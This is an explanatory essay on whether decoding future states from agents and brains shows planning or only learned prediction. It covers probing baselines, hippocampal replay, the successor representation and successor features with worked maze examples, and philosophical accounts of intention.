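# Predictive maps or plans: what decodable future states show about an agent

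## Decoded futures and where they can come from

Decoding means reading a quantity, such as a position or a word, from the activity of a brain or an artificial neural network. A researcher records the activity, trains a simple model to estimate the quantity from it, and checks the estimates against what happened. The quantity can lie in the future. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) decoded where simulated foraging agents would be up to 50 to 100 steps later.

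Decoding future states from such an agent may reveal only what it has learned about where it usually goes, not a route it has chosen. A commuter who leaves home at eight can accurately say where she will be at twenty to nine, even on a morning when she has given her route no thought. Her expectation is not a plan. Here, a plan is a represented course of action that is selected from alternatives because of where it leads and then governs the agent's actions. A predictive feature is activity that carries information about likely future states because the network learned what usually follows. The best-known formal account of such learned expectations is the successor representation, which neuroscientists have proposed as a theory of the hippocampus.

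### The vocabulary of agents and learning

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat, a robot or a game-playing program. Most terms for describing agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and the commuter example can illustrate nearly all of them.

The state is everything about the agent's situation at one moment that matters for what happens next, for example that she is at the station exit, it is 8:20, and it is raining. An action is something she can do there, such as turning left or boarding a bus. Her policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which she picks an action in each state, such as "walk when it is dry, take the bus when it is wet". The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. This definition doesn't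 specify how the agent arrives at the action, so a policy can be an unthinking habit or a rule that involves studying a street map for ten minutes.

A reward is a number that scores the immediate outcome: a point for reaching the office on time, perhaps, and a deduction for wet shoes. Since rewards arrive at different times, the agent needs a way of weighing them, and the usual device is a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. The discounted total from now on, which the field calls the return, is

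r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. A commuter who prefers a decent coffee now to a slightly better one at the office is discounting. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. One can also read γ as a survival rate, with a chance of 1 − γ at every step that everything stops. On that reading γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 steps.

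The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under its policy. Standing at a bus stop gives the commuter no reward, but the bus stop has a high value because the commuter usually reaches the office from there.

A world model represents what each action leads to, as the commuter's street map and timetable do for her. Model-based learning uses such a model, while model-free learning adjusts the policy or the value estimates by trial and error without one. The commuter's learning was model-free if she tried the station exits one after another until one regularly got her to work on time. Search is computing and comparing the outcomes of alternative courses of action at decision time. The commuter is searching when roadworks close her street and she compares the detour by the canal with the one by the market before she starts walking.

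"Model-free" describes how an agent learned, but it does not specify what a large network computes after training. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction.

An agent rarely observes the whole state. In a maze, it may see only the corridor in front of it, and two corridors may look alike, so it needs some memory of how it got there. A recurrent network supplies this memory by taking its own activity from one step as part of its input at the next, much as a reader carries the gist of earlier pages into the present one. The memory is held in the network's hidden activity, which is the activity of the units between input and output.

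### What a decoder measures

To build a decoder, or probe, a researcher records a network's hidden activity h at thousands of moments, along with the quantity of interest y for each moment. To decode a future position, y is the agent's position, for example, 50 steps later. The most common decoder is linear and computes an estimate ŷ = Wh + b. Training adjusts the weights W and the constant b until the estimates are close to the recorded values, while the network itself stays frozen. The researcher then scores the decoder on recordings not used in training, by the share of correct answers if y is a category or by the typical distance between estimate and truth if y is a position.

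A decoder's score means little without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a decoder that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Suppose a rat turns left at a junction on 80 percent of its runs. A decoder that ignores the brain and always answers "left" will be right 80 percent of the time, so only accuracy above that level is evidence that the brain activity carries information about the turn. The problem is less obvious with future positions. A slow agent will still be near its present position ten steps from now, so a decoder that has found only the present position will do well. A fair baseline for a decoded future should therefore include whatever an onlooker could work out from the agent's position, heading and surroundings.

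Activity at one moment cannot depend on events that have not happened yet, so a decoder of the future must be picking up something present or past that correlates with the future. This could be the agent's speed, a light that marks the rewarded arm of a maze, a learned expectation or a chosen route. Good baselines can rule out speed and visible cues, but they don't help much in separating a learned expectation from a chosen route, because the two usually predict the same destination.

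Decoders can also score well by memorising. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a method in 2019, which Belinkov reviews, of training the same kind of decoder on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its score from the score on the real labels. They called the difference selectivity. It tends to be high for linear decoders and low for nonlinear ones, so some of the accuracy of the more powerful decoders probably comes from memorising surface patterns. Other researchers train decoders on networks with random weights, and find that a good deal of information can be decoded even though these networks have learned nothing.

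Another risk is that a powerful decoder may compute a future state that the network does not encode. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a property that a network encodes from one that is merely computable from its activity. The two are easy to confuse when the property is a future state. If the activity contains the agent's position and the location of the food, a sufficiently expressive decoder can work out the shortest path between them, in which case the planning takes place in the decoder. This is a good reason to use linear decoders here, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

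### Information that a network holds without using

Even if a decoder passes all these checks, the network may not use the information the decoder finds. Belinkov attributes this problem to researchers training the network on its own task and then fitting the decoder separately to the frozen activity. The second step does not examine how the network produces its output. The information could be left over from earlier processing, and no later layer may use it.

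Networks do encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built synthetic tasks where they controlled whether a property affected the answer. Their decoders recovered the property well above chance even when it varied as random noise. Networks with less capacity encoded less of it, which suggests that a large network encodes irrelevant properties partly because it has room for them.

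Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what can be decoded from a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and what the model uses. They split the model's activity into about 16,000 features and ranked these by how closely each aligned with a linear decoder for truthfulness, then by how strongly the model's own "True" or "False" answer responded to each. The top hundred features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Deleting shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the decoder flipped about 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped about 1 percent. Chance would give an overlap of less than one feature, so the decoder was a better guide to what the model uses than a random pick, but still a poor one. The study covers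 only one concept in one model.

The closest example of a decoded future in this line of work comes from robotics. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They decoded task progress, the fraction of the trajectory still to come. On ordinary runs, a linear decoder on the first layer explained 95 percent of the variation. But its estimate hardly changed when the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same, so the decoder was probably relying on the images and ignoring the task. A decoder retrained on a deeper layer, with swapped instructions among its examples, did respond to the swap, but it explained only 33 percent of the variation on ordinary runs.

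They also tried to steer the robot with the signal by shifting the first layer's activity so that the decoder's output would place the task a fifth further along. The output of decoders on the later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those of the later stage.

If editing the activity along the decoded direction changes behaviour in the predicted way, the network uses something there, which decoding alone cannot show. A failed edit is weaker evidence because a network may hold the same information in several places, a caution that Barez and colleagues raise about experiments that delete information. The robot edit was also made at the first layer, where the decoder's output did not depend on the instruction. Whether the deeper, instruction-sensitive signal affects the robot's behaviour remains open.

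Decoding can establish that information is present and easy to extract, show at which layers it is strongest, and identify candidates for intervention experiments. If a paper can decode an agent's position 50 steps ahead and concludes that the agent plans 50 steps ahead, it is also claiming that the agent uses this information and chooses between alternatives, and the decoding score supports neither claim.

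### Place cells and replay

Neuroscientists met the same problem in the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory for places and events depends on. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found neurons there, now called place cells, that fire when a rat is in one part of its surroundings. The region where a cell fires is its place field. Different cells have different fields, so the activity of a few dozen of them gives a good estimate of where a moving animal is. To decode the animal's position, researchers map each cell's firing rate along a track, then use the spikes in a short window, often about 10 milliseconds, to calculate how probable each position is. When the animal enters an unfamiliar enclosure, the cells' fields rearrange to form a new map.

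Place cells also fire in fast sequences that trace a path while the animal is still, either asleep or pausing during a task. This is called replay. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reports that a replay event typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and runs through the path about twenty times faster than the animal did. The sequence can run forwards or backwards, and it can begin where the animal is or depict somewhere else. Here, too, researchers need a baseline. They commonly reassign the spikes at random among the cells, a hundred times or more, and accept an event only if it traces a more orderly path than the shuffled versions. Some shuffles destroy structure that any real neural recording has, which leads researchers to accept too many events.

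A replayed path from the animal to food may serve to strengthen a memory, even though it looks very much like a plan. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, allows both that replay may help guide future behaviour and that it may incidentally reflect groups of cells that were already wired together.

### Why the difference matters for trained agents

How useful a decoded future is to someone overseeing an artificial agent depends on where it comes from. A warehouse robot might nearly always carry its load to bay 4 but one morning select bay 7. A decoder that reads the robot's plan will show bay 7 before the robot moves, but one that reads a predictive feature may keep showing bay 4 until the robot's situation starts to resemble past ones that ended at bay 7. On ordinary days both decoders would show bay 4, so a test on those days would give them the same high score. The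 source also matters for control, because editing the plan would redirect the robot, while editing a predictive feature might do nothing.

Predictive features can be useful for monitoring. Bhardwaj and colleagues turned their progress decoder into an alarm that goes off when a robot falls behind the expected schedule, and it was competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures. The alarm works whether or not the robot's controller uses the signal, because a stall departs from what usually happens. But it relied on the first-layer decoder, which ignored the instruction, so it would presumably have missed a robot moving smoothly towards the wrong object.

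## The successor representation and successor features

Reinforcement learning has an exact way to write down an expectation such as "this robot usually ends up at bay 4". It is the successor representation (SR), which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each state, the SR gives the expected number of future visits to every state, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

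Here s is the present state, s′ is the state whose visits we are counting, and sₜ is the state t steps from now, with t starting at 0. The expression 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 if it isn't. E stands for the average over all possible futures from s under the agent's policy. A visit now adds 1 to the total, a visit one step later adds γ, and a visit two steps later adds γ². If there are finitely many states, M is a square table of numbers, or matrix, with one row for each starting state.

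### A two-step maze

Suppose a rat starts every run at S and goes to room A or room B. Room A leads to the end rooms A1 and A2, and room B leads to the end rooms B1 and B2. The run stops when the rat reaches an end room. Under its policy, the rat chooses A with probability 0.9. From A it chooses A1 with probability 0.9, and from B it chooses B1 with probability 0.9. The discount factor γ is also 0.9.

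The SR's entry for room A, starting from S, is the chance of going there times the discount for one step, or 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The rat reaches A1 on 81 percent of runs, and the discount for two steps is 0.81, so the entry for A1 is 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.6561. The whole row for S is:

| S | A | B | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.6561 | 0.0729 | 0.0729 | 0.0081 |

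Among the end rooms, A1 has by far the largest entry. A decoder that reads this row and picks the largest end-room entry will output A1 on every run and be right on 81 percent of them. This works even if the rat does no search. The rat can have built up the row over many past runs, and the row is available as soon as the rat is at S, whether or not it considers going to B.

At S the decoder only matches the baseline of always guessing A1, but once the rat has entered a middle room, it beats that baseline and is right on 90 percent of all runs. In the row for B, the entry for B1 is 0.81 and the entry for B2 is 0.09, so the decoder's output changes to B1 when the rat enters B. The forecast sharpens on the way to the goal and changes after an unusual turn only because the rat's new location has a different row, but a researcher who saw this might take it for a plan under revision.

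### From one-step probabilities to values

The SR follows from the probabilities of single steps. Let P be the matrix whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability that an agent in s, following its policy, will be in s′ one step later. Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps. For example, the two-step entry from S to A1 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the only way there is through A. In general Pᵗ holds the probabilities for t steps. The average of a quantity that is either 1 or 0 is simply the probability that it is 1, so the definition of the SR turns into a sum of matrices:

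M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

The identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, accounts for the visit the agent is making now. In the maze the sum stops after the third term, because every run is over by then. In a world where the agent never stops moving, the sum goes on forever, but there is a short way to write it. Multiplying both sides by γP gives

γPM = γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = M − I

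and therefore (I − γP)M = I, or

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2014) uses this form of the SR and credits it to Dayan. Some other authors start counting visits at the next step. This removes the identity term and divides the rest by γ, so the maze row would begin with 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The argument holds under either convention.

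The reason for computing M is that it makes values cheap. If the reward depends only on where the agent is, one can sort the discounted rewards that make up a value by the state in which they arrive. Each state then contributes its reward times the discounted number of visits:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′

or V = MR for short. Suppose A1 holds cheese worth 10 and B1 holds cheese worth 30. The value of S is 0.6561 × 10 + 0.0729 × 30 = 8.75. More usefully, the value of room A is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the value of room B is 0.81 × 30 = 24.3. A rat that knows what the cheese is worth and has the SR can work out that B is the better turn, even if it has never found cheese there. It needs two multiplications and a comparison. (The estimates still assume the old policy in later rooms, which can mislead the rat when rewards change.)

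Engineers still find this separation between where the agent goes and what it gets there attractive. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal on a simulated floor while avoiding certain areas. When those areas moved, the agent had to relearn only which places to avoid, and it adapted within a few interactions with its environment.

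The same matrix also appears in methods that don't involve planning. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) shows that it is at the core of personalised PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. PageRank models a surfer who clicks on links at random and occasionally jumps back to a starting page, and it ranks pages by how often the surfer lands on them. The probability of following another link instead of jumping back corresponds to γ.

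### Learning the SR one step at a time

An agent that doesn't know P can still learn M, by temporal-difference (TD) learning. It keeps an estimate M̂ and corrects one row after every step. When it has moved from s to s′, it updates the entry for every state j in the row for s:

M̂(s, j) ← M̂(s, j) + η [ 1(s = j) + γM̂(s′, j) − M̂(s, j) ]

The first two terms in the brackets are the target, which is one visit to s plus γ times the current row for s′. Subtracting the old entry gives the error. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

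Suppose that M̂ for the maze starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each room predicts only itself, and that η is 0.5. On its first run the rat goes from S to A. The target for A in the row for S is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the old entry is 0, so the new entry is 0.45. The rat then goes from A to A1, and the entry for A1 in the row for A becomes 0.45 in the same way. The row for S still has a zero for A1.

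The rat takes the same route on its second run. When it steps from S to A, the row for A already contains 0.45 for A1. The target for A1 in the row for S is now 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, and half of that, about 0.20, goes into the row. The row for S now predicts a room two steps away, although the update compared only neighbouring rooms. When the rat later turns into B, the entry for B in the row for S goes up and the entries for A and A1 go down. Over many runs with a small learning rate, the row settles close to the values in the table above.

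The update needs only the step the rat has just taken and two stored rows. The agent doesn't need to know P or imagine any steps. It doesn't need a reward either, so a rat can learn the SR of an empty maze by wandering around in it.

Because each update copies from the row of the next state, TD learning can join experience from separate runs. Suppose an experimenter puts the rat directly into A several times, and each time it walks to A2. The next time the rat steps from S to A in an ordinary run, the entry for A2 in the row for S goes up, even if the rat has never gone from S to A2. A decoder could then find a destination that the agent has never reached from where it is, which would look a lot like imagination even though stored predictions can produce it.

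### What a row leaves out

A row of the SR adds up visits over all future times and all possible runs, so it loses information that a route would contain.

The row for S doesn't determine the order of visits. The 0.81 for room A could mean that the rat will be there at the next step with probability 0.9, or that it will certainly be there in two steps. The row also doesn't determine which rooms connect. If A led to A1 and B1, B led to A2 and B2, and the rat picked A1 from A and A2 from B, each with probability 0.9, the row would be the same as before, but the path to B1 would go through A. A rat that had only this row would not know which way to turn for B1.

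The full matrix still determines the connections, because anyone who knows γ and every entry of M exactly can invert M and recover P. But that takes all the rows at once and a lot of calculation, and an agent that uses the SR in the ordinary way reads only a row or two. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the SR as discarding individual transitions and keeping only the totals.

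The row also doesn't show what the rat will do on a particular run. The rat turns into B on one run in ten, but the row for S is the same on that run as on the other nine. If the rat had already decided on B while it was still at S, some brain activity other than the SR would have to differ between the two kinds of run.

The entries in a row depend on the policy. If the rat chose at random at every junction, the entries for A and B would both be 0.45, and the entry for each end room would be 0.2025. In a small grid example from Carvalho and colleagues, the SR entry for one square some way from the agent is 0.16 under a random policy. Under the policy that takes the shortest path to a goal, the same entry is 0.66 because the square is on the path, while squares off the path have entries of zero. An SR can therefore look strongly directed at a goal when the policy behind it is goal-directed,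 however the agent acquired that policy.

The row also has a time horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0, the SR contains only the present state. A visit 50 steps from now adds only 0.005 to an entry when γ = 0.9, but 0.61 when γ = 0.99. An SR would probably need a γ close to 1 to support forecasts as long as those of Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

### Successor features

A table with a row for every state is fine for a maze of seven rooms, but a robot with a camera will hardly ever see the same image twice. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visits to states with features, which are measurable properties that many states share. They collect the features of a single step in a list of numbers φ and assume that the reward for the step is a weighted sum of them, φ · w. The weights w express what the agent currently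 wants. The successor features of taking action a in state s, and following policy π afterwards, are the expected discounted totals:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

where φ₁ holds the features of the first step, φ₂ those of the second, and so on. If there is one feature per state, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, successor features reduce to the SR. The agent learns ψ with the same kind of TD update as before, with φ in place of the visit count.

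Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen. The features are whether an apple, milk, a fork or a knife is present. Opening the fridge has high successor features for apple and milk, and opening the drawer has high ones for fork and knife. An agent that wants milk puts a weight of 1 on milk and 0 on everything else, and the expected return of each action follows at once:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

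The action value Q is the expected return from taking action a first and then following π. When the agent wants a fork instead, only the weights w change. If the agent isn't given the weights, it can estimate them from a sample of rewards by ordinary regression.

The choice of features limits which preferences the weights can express. If the features record only whether an apple is present, for example, no set of weights can express a preference for green apples. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a central weakness of the method because researchers often have to choose the features before they know which tasks the agent will face.

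Successor features are more plausible in trained networks than the original SR. A network's hidden activity consists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which is enough to predict features but far too few to hold an expected visit count for every possible camera image. If the activity does encode predicted features, a linear decoder could use it to detect that milk is likely to appear soon.

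### Choosing between stored policies

With successor features for several policies, an agent can do more than evaluate each of them. Barreto and colleagues call their method generalized policy improvement (GPI). For every action, the agent computes the action value under each policy it has stored, keeps the highest, and then takes the action whose highest value is largest:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w

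where i runs over the stored policies and argmax means "the action that gives the maximum".

Suppose the rat has two habits, always turning left and always turning right. From S, left leads to A and right to B. From A, left leads to A1 and right to A2, and from B, left leads to B1 and right to B2. The first habit therefore ends in A1 and the second in B2. An experimenter puts cheese worth 10 in A2. At S the rat has four action values to compare, because it can turn left or right and then follow either habit. Turning left and then following the habit of turning right leads to the cheese, so its action value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other three are zero. The rat turns left, compares again in A, and turns right, which is a route neither habit would have produced.

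Barreto and colleagues proved that if the stored values are accurate, the new policy does at least as well as the best of the old ones from every state. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ is 0.9. They also proved that the new policy performs nearly as well as the best possible policy if the agent has already learned a policy for a task with similar weights w.

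GPI is close to search in that it compares alternatives at the moment of choice, but it compares only stored predictions about fixed policies. With one more junction along each route, the maze would have eight final rooms. From S, the stored predictions cover only four of them: left-left-left, left-right-right, right-left-left and right-right-right. If the cheese is in the room at left-right-left, all the action values at S are zero and the rat has no reason to prefer either turn. An agent that traced the possible routes on a map of the maze would find the cheese. Di Ventura and colleagues similarly distinguish planning, which can construct new behaviour from a world model, from a lookup among policies the agent already has. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, because the lookup takes longer the more policies there are.

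Universal successor features, a later extension, avoid even the lookup. The network takes the weights w as input and learns to output the successor features of the best policy for those weights. The agent can then act on a new w without comparing stored policies. Its predicted destination would change as soon as its goal did, so a decoder for the warehouse robot could show bay 7 on the unusual morning without the robot having searched for anything.

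### Learning by telling futures apart

In a continuous space, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same point, so counting visits to single states doesn't work. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) instead uses the successor measure, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each region of the space. A network can learn this measure as a density, which describes how much more often the agent will visit the neighbourhood of a point than it does on average.

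This density is often learned by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell real futures from random ones. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for goal-reaching agents. The researcher takes a state and an action from a recorded trajectory and pairs them with a later state from the same trajectory. The gap between the two is random, and a gap one step longer is γ times as likely. The researcher also pairs the state and action with a random state from anywhere in the data. One part of the network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for the candidate future. Training raises the inner product of the two lists for real pairs and lowers it for random ones.

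When training has fully succeeded, the exponential of that inner product equals the probability of the future state given the present state and action, divided by the future state's overall probability in the data. In the maze, suppose for simplicity that only end rooms count as futures. From A, the rat goes to A1 with probability 0.9, against 0.81 overall, a ratio of about 1.1. From B, it goes to B1 with probability 0.9, against 0.09 overall, a ratio of 10. The two futures are equally likely from their respective middle rooms, but the network's score is much higher for the less common one. To recover the SR, one has to multiply each ratio by that future's overall probability.

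Korniak and colleagues also found that giving the network the agent's next three actions instead of one raised success rates by an average of 93 percent across 11 simulated movement and navigation tasks. They attribute part of the gain to the extra information a sequence of actions carries about where the agent is heading.

Contrastive learning and TD learning don't always learn the same predictions. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) compared them on data from several policies. Contrastive learning trains only on futures from the same trajectory, so it approximates a mixture of the policies' SRs. TD learning approximates the SR of one blended policy, including routes that switch from one trajectory to another where they cross. Lawson and colleagues also propose a method in which the network predicts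 its own internal representation of a state a random number of steps later. In a finite world with a single policy, this too approximates the SR.

*TD-JEPA* (2025) combines the two ideas by using TD learning to train a network to predict its own later representations, and the resulting predictors approximate successor features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes agents that alternate between learning a successor measure contrastively and using it to improve their policy. Several training methods therefore give a network something close to an SR, and some of them train it only to predict what comes later.

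### World models, value functions and the SR

The SR falls between a one-step world model and a value function. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, calls one-step models near-sighted and value functions far-sighted, and describes the SR as a far-sighted model of how states follow one another. The differences are easy to see in Di Ventura and colleagues' grid world, which has 104 squares, four actions and deterministic movement.

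| | One-step world model | SR | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Next state for each state and action | Expected discounted visits to every state | Expected return from each state |
| Entries for 104 squares | 416 | 10,816 | 104 |
| Predicting far ahead | Chain many single steps | Read one row | Read one number |
| Depends on the policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Depends on rewards | No | Only through the policy | Yes |

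An agent with a one-step model has to apply it 20 times to predict where it will be in 20 steps, and small errors can build up along the way. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) presents this as a reason to learn a generator of distant future states directly from the successor measure. Such a generator produces a likely future state without generating the states in between. AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) describes the trade-off as one of timing, since a value function handles the long horizon during training and a one-step model handles it during use. The SR also handles it during training.

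A value function does this during training too, but it stores only one number per state. If the only cheese is in A1 and is worth 10, the value of S is 6.56. The same number could come from cheese in any other room, so a decoder can't recover a destination from it.

With an SR, distant states are present in the agent's activity all the time, whereas with a one-step model they need to appear only while the agent is simulating them. But a decoder could find distant futures at every moment even if the agent had no SR. If the rat's brain activity merely differed from room to room, a linear decoder trained on enough runs could learn that S usually leads to A1 and reach the same 81 percent. The predictive map would then be in the decoder. An SR in the brain or network should also produce similar activity in two places that look different but lead to the same destinations, because their rows in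 the SR would be similar.

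## What a plan has that a prediction of one's own future lacks

Three premises lead from learned prediction to a limit on what decoding can show:

1. Learning to predict can give an agent features that carry its expected future states under its policy.
2. Where behaviour and environment are regular, a decoder can recover future states from these features.
3. Neither learning such features nor reading them requires the agent to compare courses of action at decision time.

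If all three are true, decoding an agent's future states is not enough to show that the agent has a plan. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, arguing that separate evidence is needed for the information a model holds about possible futures, the process that constructs this information, and the information's influence on the choice.

### Objections to the premises

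An agent that learns only from rewards may still have predictive features, even though it isn't trained to predict where it will be. The value of a state depends on where the agent goes from there, so a network that estimates values well can use information about where the agent is heading. The premise about learning is only that prediction can produce such features. That is enough to block the inference from decoding to a plan, because anyone who makes that inference has to rule out the other explanation. Even if the network has no predictive features, the decoder itself can learn that S usually leads to A1.

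The premise about regularity seems not to apply if researchers test agents in irregular settings, such as a new maze on every run. Researchers can also limit what the decoder is able to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder limited in this way, which predicts every step of an agent's route at once from a fixed set of activations. A decoder that predicted one action at a time, with its earlier predictions as input, could put together a sensible route by itself, because those predictions would constrain the later ones. Success with the one-shot decoder in unfamiliar mazes might therefore look like proof of a plan.

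Decoding an agent's route in a new maze would be good evidence that the network's activity contains the route, but the route could still be a prediction rather than a plan. An agent that always heads for the nearest food behaves regularly even in mazes it has never visited, and a network that has learned this tendency can represent the expected route through a new maze.

It is also hard to remove every shortcut. Sion gave the language model Gemma-4-31B written descriptions of small branching worlds, asked it to choose between two opening moves, and tried to decode a state on the branch it did not choose. The first target was the final state on that branch, but in all 300 pilot worlds this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a decoder could have found it without any information about paths. Sion switched to a state halfway along the branch. The decoder then got both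 worlds right in 2.0 percent of matched pairs, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. The low score is weak evidence about Gemma, because the decoder also had trouble recovering some labels that appeared in the prompt. Sion later found that a decoder could also identify the corresponding state on the chosen branch and work out the unchosen one by elimination.

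The premise that predictive features need no comparison at decision time is plausible for a stored table but less so for a large network. A network with universal successor features takes a new goal as input and outputs predictions for the best policy for that goal. For goals not seen in training, it may have to compare routes somewhere between input and output. The training method allows this but doesn't require it, because similar goals often have similar best policies and the network can instead interpolate between policies it has learned. Finding out which it does requires evidence about the network's computation, which a decoding score doesn't provide.

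The argument does not settle whether the agent plans. Agents with plans usually have decodable futures too, so successful decoding should raise our confidence that the agent has a plan. How much depends on how often decoding would succeed without a plan. If it succeeds in 95 percent of agents that plan and in 80 percent of similar agents that only predict, a success multiplies the odds of a plan by 95/80, or about 1.2. If decoding nearly always failed in agents that only predict, the same success would be much stronger evidence.

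### Intentions as beliefs about oneself

Some philosophers would object to the contrast itself because they think an intention is a kind of prediction. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting the result of not having studied, or may have decided to fail. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that the student has a belief about the future in both cases, and that the belief is an intention if it rests on reasoning about what to do. Ordinary speech gives this view some support, since people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", and it sounds odd to add "but I might not" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), refused to base a theory on the intuitive difference between predicting something and expressing an intention, so an appeal to common sense won't settle the matter.

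Plans can still differ from predictive features even if intentions are beliefs. On Marušić and Schwenkler's view, a belief counts as an intention because of how the agent arrived at it. The student who decided to fail arrived at the belief by reasoning about what to do. A predictive feature comes from what usually followed in the past, and an agent can have one without such reasoning.

A plan and a prediction also differ in what should change when behaviour doesn't match them. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe, gives the example of a shopper with a shopping list and a detective who follows him and lists what he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. TD learning changes a row of the SR to fit the rat's behaviour, as the detective changes his list to fit the basket. When the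 rat at S turns into B, the update raises the entry for B and lowers the entry for A. A rat that had planned to reach A1 and found itself in B would have a reason to turn round.

### Four marks of a plan

A plan differs from a predictive feature by four marks:

- Alternatives: the agent represents or generates more than one course of action.
- Selection: it picks one of them for the outcome it leads to.
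- Control: the selected course governs the agent's later actions.
- Responsiveness: the selection answers to the agent's present goal and to where its actions lead at present, so a different goal or a blocked path can change the result.

The commuter facing roadworks shows all four. She considers detours by the canal and by the market, and picks the canal because it is quicker. Ten minutes later, she turns left at the bridge because she picked the canal. If the towpath had been flooded, she would have gone by the market.

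The alternatives can be incomplete routes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that plans are typically partial and that people fill them in as circumstances change. The commuter can choose the canal route without deciding which side of the towpath to walk on. Predictive-processing theory, which treats the brain as a prediction machine, offers a definition of planning as imagining a future goal state as already real and then inferring the steps that lead to it. In *Planning, prospective memory, and decision-making*, Basso (2013) makes a related criticism of this definition, objecting that the goal state people imagine at the outset is accurate only in some circumstances.

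The agent doesn't have to consider the alternatives one at a time either. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) propose a network, called a spacetime attractor, in which many routes compete at once. Each neuron represents being at one place after a certain number of moves, for example at the corner after three. Neurons for successive moves excite each other if the agent can get from one place to the other in a single move. Neurons for different places at the same time inhibit each other. The network also receives the agent's location and the locations of rewards as input. Its activity is spread out at first and then settles on one route. It reliably settles on the shorter of two routes, and when they are equally good, its choice varies from trial to trial. This is search in the sense that the network compares the outcomes of alternatives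 at decision time, although Jensen and colleagues contrast it with step-by-step search.

The spacetime attractor shows how an agent can keep to a plan and still be ready to change course, two demands that seem to conflict. Bratman describes intentions as states that control conduct and that people tend to keep without reconsidering them. In the spacetime attractor, the represented route shifts one step closer to the present after each move, so the agent can follow it to the end without recomputing it. But the route also depends on continued reward input. When Jensen and colleagues set that input to zero after the network had settled, the route dissolved into diffuse activity around the agent's location.

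### Published definitions

Researchers who study animals tend to emphasise that planning involves choosing among alternatives. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes planning as using predictive models of the environment to evaluate and select actions, and warns that habits and learned action values can produce the same behaviour. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* starts from the ideal of comparing the expected value of every possible plan. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so real animals have to cut the comparison short, for example by using stored values for the branches they don't explore. Much of what we would call planning therefore relies partly on looking up stored values.

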